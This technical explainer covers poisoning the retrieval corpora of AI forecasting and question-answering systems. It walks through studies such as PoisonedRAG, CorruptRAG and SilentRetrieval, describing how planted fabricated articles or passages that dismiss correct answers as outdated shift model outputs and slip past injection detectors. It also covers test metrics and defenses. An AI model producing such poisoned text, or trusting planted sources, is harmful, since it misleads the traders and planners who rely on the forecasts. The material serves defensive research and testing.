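# Poisoning the Sources of Retrieval-Based AI Forecasters: How to Test for It and Defend Against It

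## Retrieval-based forecasters and what it means to poison their sources

An AI forecaster uses a large language model to answer a question about the future with a probability. A model on its own has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The best forecasters therefore search for recent news and give it to the model before it answers. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model draws on passages the system fetches for the question as well as on what it learned in training. The system's corpus is the body of text it searches, which may be a news archive, a company's documents or the open web. Corpus poisoning means adding text to the corpus so that the system retrieves it for a chosen question and gives a different answer.

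In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked such a system, among other questions, whether Tether, the company behind a widely used dollar-linked cryptocurrency, would be insolvent in 2025. Using genuine news, the system gave a probability of 0.15. Lu and Zhang then had a language model write five fabricated news articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings, and added them to the archive. The system's forecast rose to 0.95. Traders on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay out if an event happens, had put the probability at 0.09, and the question resolved NO.

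This case is extreme, but it shows the failure clearly. It is one of the largest shifts among 500 questions, across which five articles pushing towards YES moved the forecast by about 0.2 on average. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that is tiny by current standards. It received all five articles, and its written reasoning cited them as "recent confirmed developments" while discounting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Larger models have this problem too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that leading commercial models follow a single fabricated article in most cases once they have been shown it.

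### From the question to a probability

Lu and Zhang's system follows a design that *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described two years earlier. The system starts with a yes/no question that comes with some background, a resolution criterion (the exact conditions under which the answer counts as yes) and a closing date.

A language model first turns the question into search queries. Halawi and colleagues noticed that simply asking for queries overlooked side considerations, so they also had the model break the question into sub-questions and search for each. For an election, the simple request leads to polling data, and the sub-questions add campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events. Lu and Zhang search with five generated queries plus the question itself.

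The queries then go to the retriever, the component that ranks the corpus against a query and passes on the top results. Halawi and colleagues used commercial news search services. Lu and Zhang built their own archive of 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection of news pages, and ranked them by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. Training arranges these lists so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. One can picture each text as an arrow in space, with related texts pointing in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

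cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the question's is (3, 4), one article's is (4, 3) and another's is (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5. The first article scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the second 15/25 = 0.60, so the first ranks higher. The retriever scores every article and returns the k best, which is called "top-k retrieval". *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes the same procedure as standard. Lu and Zhang set k to 20 and considered only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The score does not depend on whether an article is true, and a false report about Tether's reserves will have much the same embedding as an accurate one.

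Another call to a language model rates each retrieved article for relevance. Halawi and colleagues used a cheaper model for this and gave it only the headline and the first 250 words, which cut the cost by 70%. Lu and Zhang used a scale from 1 to 6, dropped everything below 4 and kept at most ten articles. This step filters out irrelevant articles, so it is unlikely to remove a fabricated article written specifically for the question.

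The system then condenses each remaining article into a short summary of the points relevant to the question. The summaries go into the model's context, which is the text given to it when it answers. A summary keeps an article's claims but loses much of the wording that might have helped a careful reader judge them.

Finally, the model writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. Its output varies from run to run, so the system asks several times and combines the answers. Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme answers or leaves them out. Lu and Zhang used the median of five answers. If those are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, the mean is 0.24, but the median is 0.15, unaffected by the outlier. Combining answers protects only against random error, because all five runs use the same summaries, and a false claim in them pushes all five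 answers in the same direction.

Larger systems repeat the search many times. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents (copies of a model that choose their own searches) each make up to six searches and commit to a forecast. A supervising model then reads all ten and may search again. It replaces their average with its own number only if its confidence is high. The system that xAI built around its Grok models averages eight independent forecasts and has no supervisor. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial forecaster from the start-up FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, more than most users will look at, and after five minutes it answered 7%.

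### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 0.15 is hard to call right or wrong, so forecasters use scores that reward good probabilities over many questions. The most common is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On the Tether question, the clean forecast scores 0.15² = 0.0225 and the poisoned one scores 0.95² = 0.9025, about forty times higher. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Halawi and colleagues point out that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probability. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, now publishes a rescaled version. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), 50% on the new scale corresponds to answering 0.5 to every question and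 100% to perfect foresight, and the rescaling doesn't change the rankings.

The forecaster that the five articles misled in the Tether case was already a poor one, so we can infer little about a good forecaster from its behaviour alone. With no planted articles, Lu and Zhang's small forecaster scored 0.250 over the 500 questions, no better than answering 0.5 every time and worse than the 0.159 it scored without any news. Retrieval had given it a bias towards yes that grew with the number of articles. Market prices scored 0.074.

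Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance happen. If 35 of 100 such events happen instead, the gap at that level is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across all levels, weighted by the number of forecasts at each. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. About 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved YES, so a program that answered 0.15 to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated without helping its user see which events were more likely. Its Brier score would have been 0.127, better than that of every forecaster in their study.

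Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p). They show how much evidence a change of forecast implies. The clean Tether forecast corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and the poisoned one to 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the five articles multiplied the odds by about 108. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, that jump makes sense only if such articles were about 108 times as likely to appear if Tether was failing as if it was not. A verified bankruptcy filing might justify that jump, but articles that anyone could have published do not. Odds also distinguish shifts that look the same as probabilities. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 multiplies them by about 12.

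### Who relies on these forecasters

In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and a founder of Mantic, a British competitor, says customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. AI forecasts appeal to customers partly because of their price. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a forecast from human superforecasters, the people with the best records at this kind of prediction, can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

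The forecasts have also become good. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 against 0.149 for the combined human crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines forecasts from several models. This is recognisably the 2024 design with better parts. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is well within what chance could produce and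 down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) challenges the parity claim because ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human baseline from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. The exact ranking matters little for poisoning. These systems are accurate enough that people trade and plan on their output, which gives someone a reason to tamper with it.

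### What the attacker can do

Two papers, one by Lu and Zhang and the other by Zhang and Stadie, study nearly the same weak attacker. The attacker knows the forecasting question and wants to push the probability up or down. They can publish text but cannot alter the model, its instructions or the retriever, and they cannot see the queries or the retrieved passages. They don't need to know which model will answer.

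An attacker can easily publish planted articles. Lu and Zhang list several outlets for them, including the attacker's own websites, content farms, imitations of news agencies and platforms that carry users' posts. Zhang and Stadie note that the search indexes behind deployed forecasters include paid press-release wires and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers. They also note that fabricated releases sent through such channels moved share prices before language models were involved. In both studies, the planted articles are ordinary news prose dated before the forecast. Lu and Zhang's articles may not mention the forecasting question or the market.

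The attacker also doesn't need to force a particular answer. A shift of 0.2 may be enough to help someone who trades against the forecaster's users. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Tether fails costs 9 cents. A user who trusts the clean forecast of 0.15 expects to gain 6 cents per contract. A poisoned forecast of 0.95 raises that expected gain to 86 cents, which makes the user more eager to buy and benefits whoever is selling.

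Both studies leave out some of the attacker's difficulties. The researchers inserted articles into their own frozen archives rather than publishing them on the web. A real attacker has to wait for a crawler to find the article, which may never happen, and Lu and Zhang expect that this would raise the number of articles needed. The attacker also has to know the question, which is trivial for a public prediction market but much harder for a hedge fund's private query.

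Corpus poisoning differs from prompt injection, though both can arrive on a web page that the system retrieves. In a prompt injection, the page contains instructions, possibly hidden from human readers, that tell the model to drop its task and do something else. The attack works if the model treats the page's text as a command. A poisoned news article contains a false claim instead of a command, and the model is doing its assigned task when it weighs that claim in its forecast. A defender who scans incoming pages for hidden instructions will therefore find nothing wrong with the Tether articles.

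Poisoning the training data happens earlier than poisoning the corpus and changes the model itself. Tran and colleagues describe a form called a backdoor, in which an attacker interferes with training so that the retriever or the language model misbehaves only when a certain trigger appears in the query or in a retrieved text. A forecaster with a poisoned corpus recovers on its next run once the planted articles are gone, but deleting web pages does not repair a model with a backdoor. The two kinds of poisoning can overlap, since a developer may later train a model on the same archive that the attacker poisoned.

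Attackers also differ in how much they know. Many of the corpus-poisoning attacks that Tran and colleagues survey assume access to the retriever, which lets the attacker tune a passage's wording until it ranks highly. One example is PoisonedRAG, an early attack on question-answering systems. Lu and Zhang did not tune their articles this way.

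## What the question-answering experiments showed

Researchers developed corpus poisoning on factual questions because they are simple to test. Each question has a known answer, the researcher picks a wrong one, and the attack succeeds if the system gives that wrong answer. Most of the methods and the best-known numbers come from this work, but published success rates for the same attack range from 13% to 97%, depending on how the researchers set up the system.

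### Getting a passage retrieved

Early attacks aimed only at the retriever. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, took an ordinary passage and replaced its words, one at a time, with whatever brought its embedding closer to those of a large set of sample questions. They were looking for the passage a that maximises

(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a)

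where E(q) and E(a) are the embeddings of a question and of the passage, and the sum runs over all |Q| sample questions. They used the retriever's own parameters to choose each replacement, so anyone repeating the attack needs a copy of the retriever. The finished passages were gibberish, but the ranking depends only on the embeddings.

Zhong and colleagues inserted these passages into the 2.6 million texts that come with Natural Questions, a standard collection of questions people typed into a search engine. They then counted how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for questions they had not used in the tuning. With Contriever, a popular open retriever, this happened for 84% of questions when they planted one passage and 98% when they planted ten. Other retrievers were less vulnerable. With one version of DPR, a retriever trained on matched questions and passages,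 a single planted passage never reached the top 20, and fifty did so for 19% of questions. Fifty passages tuned on these general-knowledge questions also reached Contriever's top 20 for 94% of queries in a collection of financial questions and answers.

Passages tuned for one retriever almost never worked on another. Success rates were below 0.5% between closely related retrievers and zero between different families. The passages also failed completely against BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. According to *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), the attack also assumes access to a complete training set of queries. An attacker targeting a forecaster that uses a commercial news search has neither the retriever nor the queries.

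Gibberish passages can also fill a model's context and still rarely produce the attacker's answer. Zhong and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their results do not show how a language model would answer. In a small case study, they started each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan and tuned only the rest. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 60% of questions, where a person reading the search results would see the slogan. In a later test on Natural Questions, gibberish passages of this kind filled 99% of the places in the context, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

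### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

That test comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who set out to control the answer as well. Their attacker has M target questions and picks a wrong answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. The attacker may add N passages per question and wants to maximise

(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The retriever searches the genuine corpus D and the planted passages Γ together (D ∪ Γ) and picks the k passages closest to question Qᵢ. The model answers from those passages. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the answer matches the attacker's choice Rᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the expression gives the share of target questions on which the attack succeeds.

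An attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because the parameters of a commercial model are secret, searching over possible texts takes a lot of computation, and a text tuned for one model may fail on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two conditions that each planted passage should meet. The passage should rank among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model should give the attacker's answer when the passage is its only context (the generation condition). They reasoned that a passage that produces the attacker's answer alone is also more likely to do so alongside other passages. The generation condition is a lenient test, because a real context usually contains genuine passages that contradict the planted one.

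An attack's success rate is roughly the product of how often each of the two conditions is met. If a planted passage enters the context for 90% of questions and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 72% of questions. The gibberish passages entered the context for nearly every question but had almost no effect on the model's answers.

The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question ranks very well because no text is more similar to the question, but it makes no claim. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies, the retriever returned them every time, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They also planted false claims with nothing added to help the ranking. These took about half of the places in the context, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

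Each poisoned passage has two parts. The first is a short text, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer. The attacker checks that a model shown only this text gives that answer, and if it doesn't, the language model tries again. On average, it needed between one and three attempts. The second part serves only to raise the passage's ranking. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself, which asserts nothing and so leaves the claim in the first part intact. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can tune the wording further.

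The ranking part matters more for some corpora than for others. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the plain false claims took 99% of the places without the ranking part and succeeded on every question. A false text that stays on the subject may therefore need no tuning.

### How Zou and colleagues reached 97%

Zou and colleagues used three collections of texts: Natural Questions with 2,681,468, HotpotQA with 5,233,329, and MS MARCO, drawn from web search, with 8,841,823. From each they took 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages for each question, and the retriever returned five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model and an attacker who did not know the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions,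 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across all eight models they tried, the lowest success rate on Natural Questions was 88%. When the attacker knew the retriever, the three rates with PaLM 2 were 97%, 94% and 90%, no higher than before.

An attack counted as successful if the system's response contained the attacker's answer as a string of characters. This measure can count a response that mentions the wrong answer only to reject it, so the researchers also read the responses. Judged this way, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% against GPT-4 and was almost unchanged against PaLM 2. Before the attack, the system correctly answered only 70% of the questions chosen from Natural Questions.

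It matters much more that the number of planted passages equalled the number retrieved. On Natural Questions, planted texts took 96% of the places in the context, so the context usually held five false passages and nothing else. The 97% figure therefore applies when an attacker has taken over the whole context. That is a realistic danger for an obscure question with little genuine text about it, but much less so for a forecast about an election that every newspaper covers.

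The ablations, in which the researchers changed one setting at a time, support this. The attack's success rate rose with the number of planted passages until they filled the five retrieval places, then levelled off. When the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, genuine passages filled the remaining places and the success rate fell. With 50 retrieved passages, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Changing the retriever, the similarity measure or the order of the two parts of each planted passage made little difference.

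The attack also succeeded less often against more elaborate systems. Zou and colleagues tried two designs that assess retrieved text before using it, and success on Natural Questions fell to 77% and 78%. They also tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, which is closer to a modern forecaster. The attack on it succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. A large archive offered less protection, since success was still 95% when they put the passages for Natural Questions into a Wikipedia archive of 21 million texts.

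Zou and colleagues judged all the defenses they tried insufficient, although some of them helped:

- Rewording the question before the search cut success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. A forecaster that writes its own search queries already does something similar.
- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because the language model had written each planted text differently.
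- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, could catch most planted passages only by throwing out many genuine ones.
- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five lowered success on HotpotQA from 99% to 41%, at the price of a much longer context.

The last of these is a substantial reduction but falls well short of safety. It also depends on the attacker planting no more than five passages. When Zou and colleagues planted more, the attack's success rate rose again.

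### Doing it with one passage

*PoisonedRAG* dates from early 2024, and the models it tested are long out of date. Later researchers mostly kept its two conditions and asked whether the attack could work with less. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that five planted texts per question take a lot of effort to plant and are conspicuous, and that PoisonedRAG works only if its texts outnumber those supporting the correct answer. Their own results weaken the second point. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it still succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with GPT-4o. One planted text often has little to compete with, which helps explain this result. For most of the 50 questions they checked, fewer than three of the top five genuine passages were relevant.

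Their attack, CorruptRAG, improves on this by planting a text that mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as out of date. This exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information. In one version the text says this bluntly, and in the other a language model rewrites it as ordinary prose. With one planted text per question on the Natural Questions dataset, the blunt version succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 89% with GPT-4o, while the rewritten version succeeded 95% and 85% of the time.

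The CorruptRAG results also weaken the case for dilution as a defense. The attack's success rate stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30. Adding passages that support the correct answer cut the success rate of the one-text version of PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% but left both versions of CorruptRAG at about 80%. More genuine text evidently helps against a bare false claim, but far less against one that gives the model a reason to discount the genuine text.

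The attacker has to know the correct answer to dismiss it, which is easy for a settled fact. A question about the future has no correct answer yet, but an attacker can usually guess what the genuine coverage will say, and news articles routinely report that earlier accounts are out of date. The method may therefore carry over naturally to forecasts, though Zhang and colleagues tested it only on factual questions.

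CorruptRAG texts resemble prompt injections because they tell the model what to believe, so Zhang and colleagues tested them against two defenses designed for injected instructions. A language model acting as a detector caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine texts. Telling the answering model to ignore instructions in retrieved text reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 78% to 63% but had almost no effect on CorruptRAG. The blunt version of CorruptRAG reads more like an argument with the reader than a news report, so a detector built for that argumentative style might do better.

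Some attacks aim to change the slant of an answer without changing its facts. Zhang and colleagues describe one called Phantom, whose planted text biases the answer when a query contains a specific trigger word. They also cite an attack by Chen and colleagues (2024) on the opinions a system expresses. Slant is more like a forecast than a wrong name or date is, because slant and probability both come in degrees.

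### Making the text read well

Gibberish and passages that open with someone's search query are easy to spot, so Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tried to create a single document that ranks well in retrieval, controls the answer and reads naturally. The attack starts from the genuine passage that ranks highest for the question and adjusts its wording, within a limit on how strange the text may become. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in the same style. The adjustment is needed because the new sentence changes the embedding of the whole passage. Without it, the finished document reached the top ten for only 38% of questions, compared with 85% for the full method.

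With one document per question and a corpus of 361,000 passages, the attack succeeded on 57.5% of Natural Questions. This is well below the earlier figures, partly because Qian used a stricter measure of success, in which GPT-4 read each answer and judged whether it endorsed the false claim. Qian also ran PoisonedRAG with a single document, and it succeeded 64.3% of the time by string matching but 48.2% by GPT-4's judgment.

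Even the stricter figures probably overstate the effect of the planted claims, because something else seems to produce a good part of the successes. When Qian tested a version of the document with no false claim, the judge still recorded success on 21.3% of questions. Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages had a success rate of 38.4% in Qian's study, but similar passages had reached only 1% in Zou and colleagues' tests and 2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini. The comparisons within Qian's study are therefore more informative than the absolute success rates.

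The readability results are clearer. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents, 150 from each group. Based on their combined ratings, 7.3% of the genuine documents were suspicious, compared with 14.7% of Qian's planted documents, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 83.3% of the gibberish. The difference between Qian's documents and the genuine ones could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

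Qian's attack also transfers between retrievers, which Zhong and colleagues' passages did not. Documents tuned on Contriever reached the top ten results for an average of 65% of questions on five other retrievers, including commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, and the attack's success rate on those retrievers averaged 39%. An attacker who cannot copy a forecaster's retriever may therefore do reasonably well by tuning documents on a free one.

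A larger corpus helped the defender a little. As Qian increased it from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions with a planted document in the top ten results fell from 86% to 74%, and the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 42%. The success rate fell faster, presumably because the planted document appeared alongside better genuine passages. Qian reports that attacks were also less effective on expanded corpora in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defenses.

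### What happens in a more realistic pipeline

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the retriever a ready-made passage, and the model read whatever the retriever returned. Commercial systems usually cut long documents into chunks, embed each chunk separately, and pass the best candidates to a reranker. This second model reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match, which is slower than comparing embeddings but more accurate.

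In June 2026, Nie, Li and colleagues tested existing attacks with and without these steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88.2% without the steps to 13.3% with them. Joint-GCG, which tunes its text against the retriever and the answering model together, fell from 94.3% to 32.2%, and the RAG Paradox fell from 90.2% to 15.1%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA and MS MARCO and with five other answering models. Across the four studies, PoisonedRAG's success depended greatly on the set-up.

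| Study | Set-up for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five planted texts, five retrieved, PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Nie and colleagues | Retrieval only, GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One planted text, five retrieved, GPT-4o-mini | 69% |
| Qian | One planted text, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 as judge | 48.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | Chunking, retrieval and reranking, GPT-4o | 13.3% |

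Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the attacker tunes a whole document, but the system ranks chunks of it. One chunk may contain the words that get the document retrieved and another the false claim, so neither is much use to the attacker. They measured this effect by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to the question. A ratio near 1 means that the best chunk matches the question about as well as the whole document does. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG. Rerankers add to the attacker's problem because they give higher scores to chunks that make sense by themselves and answer the question.

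This is good news for defenders, but I would not rely on the exact size of the drop.

Only about 20 words fit in 128 characters, and the paper does not state which chunk size produced the fall to 13.3%. Qian found a much smaller effect from reranking alone. It cut SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, or to 51.2% when Qian also tuned the documents against the reranker. Adding keyword search and a vote over answers from separate passages, an idea taken from the RobustRAG defense, lowered the rate to between 21% and 26%. Qian inserted each document as a single, unchunked passage, so chunking may weaken an attack more than reranking does, although the attacks also differed.

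Nie and colleagues also built an attack for the full pipeline. They wrote each part of the document to make sense and support the false answer on its own, and tuned the text against both a retriever and a reranker. The attack's median on their similarity measure was 0.81 at the smallest chunk size. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 92.2% of Natural Questions, about the same as in the simple system. Its weakest results, between 70% and 77%, came with 128-character chunks in systems that embed the whole document before splitting it. Against four published defenses, it succeeded between 65% and 86% of the time.

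That attack requires more of the attacker, who needs open models of the same general type as the target's or at least a way to query the reranker's scores. The paper also has inconsistencies. Its text reports a loss of 19 percentage points when the attack omits the component that keeps each chunk coherent, but its table shows a loss of 49. The broad finding that an attacker can adapt to chunking and reranking agrees with Qian's smaller recovery, but the 92% figure needs confirmation from another team.

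The collapse of the older attacks offers only limited reassurance for forecasters. Chunking and reranking defeat texts that depend on a trick to rank highly. Lu and Zhang's planted articles needed no such trick, and rerankers are built to rank coherent articles that directly address the question highly.

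## Designing a test when the output is a probability

The question-answering experiments checked whether the response contained the attacker's answer. That check does not work for a forecast, because there is no correct probability of Tether's insolvency to compare it with, and nobody knows the outcome until the question resolves. A forecaster that goes from 0.15 to 0.40 has moved a long way towards the answer the attacker wants while still answering "probably not". The tester therefore has to run the forecaster on clean sources, run it again with planted articles in the corpus, and measure the difference between the two probabilities.

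The attacker's task is also mostly easier. A planted passage has to contradict a fact that genuine passages support if it is to make a system name the wrong person as head of OpenAI. An article meant to move a forecast only has to report a plausible development that would make the outcome likelier, and genuine coverage seldom says that an invented event didn't happen. Zhang and Stadie asked their rebuilt version of xAI's Grok forecaster to predict Disney's share return over the next five days. With genuine news, the average forecast was a rise of 1.4%. It became a fall of 2.4% when they added an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission. One of the system's written rationales still mentioned the strong box office of Disney's latest film, but gave more weight to the fine and other risks.

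A tester has to decide how close a planted article may come to stating the outcome. In the Tether case, Lu and Zhang print an article reporting that the company has filed for bankruptcy. They told the writing model not to claim that the question had resolved, but a bankruptcy filing comes very close to that. Part of the jump to 0.95 may therefore come from the forecaster treating a false fact as true, much as in the question-answering tests. Zhang and Stadie set stricter rules. Their articles on shares contain no price figures or forecasts, and their articles on prediction-market questions may include invented numbers and quotations but may not state the resolution. These rules weaken the attack only slightly, since stating the conclusion outright raised the share of changed decisions by only 7.3 percentage points.

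### How much evidence a shift implies

Bayes' rule has a convenient form in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(article | yes) / P(article | no)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the article is to appear if the answer is yes than if it is no. Going from 0.15 to 0.25 raises the odds from 0.176 to 0.333, which implies a ratio of about 1.9. The Tether jump to 0.95 implied a ratio of about 108.

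A ratio of 1.9 may be reasonable. News reports expressing concern are probably more common before an insolvency than at other times, and a careful analyst who couldn't verify such a report might also go to 0.25. A tester therefore can't count every shift as a failure, because a forecaster that ignored new reports would resist poisoning but be useless.

Several articles can produce a large combined ratio even if none looks decisive by itself. If a model treats five articles as independent evidence and gives each a ratio of only 2.55, the ratios multiply to about 108. One article would move the forecast from 0.15 to about 0.31. Multiplying is correct only when the reports are independent, and five articles from the same attacker are not independent. If one is false, the others almost certainly are too, so together they should count for little more than one.

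The average change in log-odds is a useful addition to the average change in probability because it gives proper weight to shifts near 0 and 1. Neither study reports it. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so a tester has to clip forecasts first, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Probability shift, reversal rate and exposure

Lu and Zhang measure the probability shift as

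Δp = (attacked forecast − clean forecast) × s

where s is +1 if the attacker wants YES and −1 if the attacker wants NO. If an attacker who wants NO gets a forecast down from 0.60 to 0.45, the shift is +0.15.

The reversal rate covers only forecasts that opposed the attacker to begin with, and gives the share of these that crossed to the attacker's side. It is the main measure for Zhang and Stadie; Lu and Zhang report it as the flip rate. On a yes/no question the boundary is 0.5, which can mislead in both directions:

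| Clean forecast | Attacked forecast | Shift | Odds multiplied by | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | 15.5 | No |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 | 1.08 | Yes |

For a trader, 0.5 is usually the wrong boundary. If a contract costs 9 cents, a forecast of 0.05 is a reason to sell and a forecast of 0.15 is a reason to buy. An attacker who moves the forecast from one to the other reverses the trade, but a reversal rate measured at 0.5 doesn't count the change. A tester who knows how users act on the forecasts should set the boundary at the probability where those actions change.

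Within one experiment, an attack can also look weak on one measure and strong on the other. Against one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters, five articles arguing for NO shifted forecasts by an average of only 0.077 but reversed 65% of those that had favoured YES. The average covers all 500 questions, including many whose forecasts were already low and had little room to fall.

Forecasts of share returns have a different boundary because they are percentages that change direction at zero. Many are small, so a trivial change can count as a reversal. Zhang and Stadie therefore also set a minimum move that a user would act on, 1.5 percentage points for most five-day questions, and label anything smaller "no call". Under this rule, the Disney forecast went from no call to down. They call any change between up, down and no call a decision flip. This measure doesn't depend on which direction an attacker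 wants, so it can also describe the effect of a genuine article.

Their "amplification" measure is the percentage of forecasts already on the attacker's side that stay there, so a forecast that doesn't move at all counts as amplified. On share questions it was 90% with a planted article, but it was already 83% between two clean runs.

Exposure is the share of runs in which a planted article enters the context. In a system with ten agents, Zhang and Stadie count a run as exposed if any agent retrieved the article. If that agent's forecast moves by 0.5 and the others don't change, the average moves by 0.05, so exposure can affect a much smaller part of the forecast in a large system than in one that forecasts once. Lu and Zhang instead report the share of planted articles that the system retrieves and keeps. If they plant five and the system keeps one, their figure is 20%, although the run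 is exposed.

### The two studies side by side

| | Lu and Zhang | Zhang and Stadie |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, July 2024 to August 2025 | 183 questions on share returns and 308 yes/no questions from prediction markets and ForecastBench, all from 2026 |
| Archive | 17.4 million articles; each search covers the previous 60 days | Nine archives of 2,867 to 4,521 passages, each covering two weeks |
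| Models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.20 |
| Systems | Three versions of one pipeline | Eight, including rebuilt versions of the AIA and Grok forecasters |
| Planted articles | One to ten per question | One in the main attack, up to sixteen in later tests |
| Attacker's direction | YES, NO, or the opposite of the clean forecast | Chosen before the runs |

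Lu and Zhang randomly drew 500 questions from 734 resolved ones that news could plausibly inform. Two of their forecasters use the Qwen model. One reads up to ten articles per question, while the other, which they call calibrated, reads at most five and is told to rely on base rates and distrust speculative reports. The third forecaster uses Hermes, to test whether articles written by one model also work on another. The study took about 90 hours of computing on one type of older graphics processor.

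Zhang and Stadie chose prediction-market questions that were open on the as-of date, resolved within 45 days and had a market price between 0.05 and 0.95. The attacker usually argued against the market's favourite. Five of their eight systems search for evidence and forecast once, differing only in how they retrieve passages. A sixth repeats the process eight times and takes the median forecast. The model fees were about $1,750, so a company that sells forecasts could afford a test on this scale.

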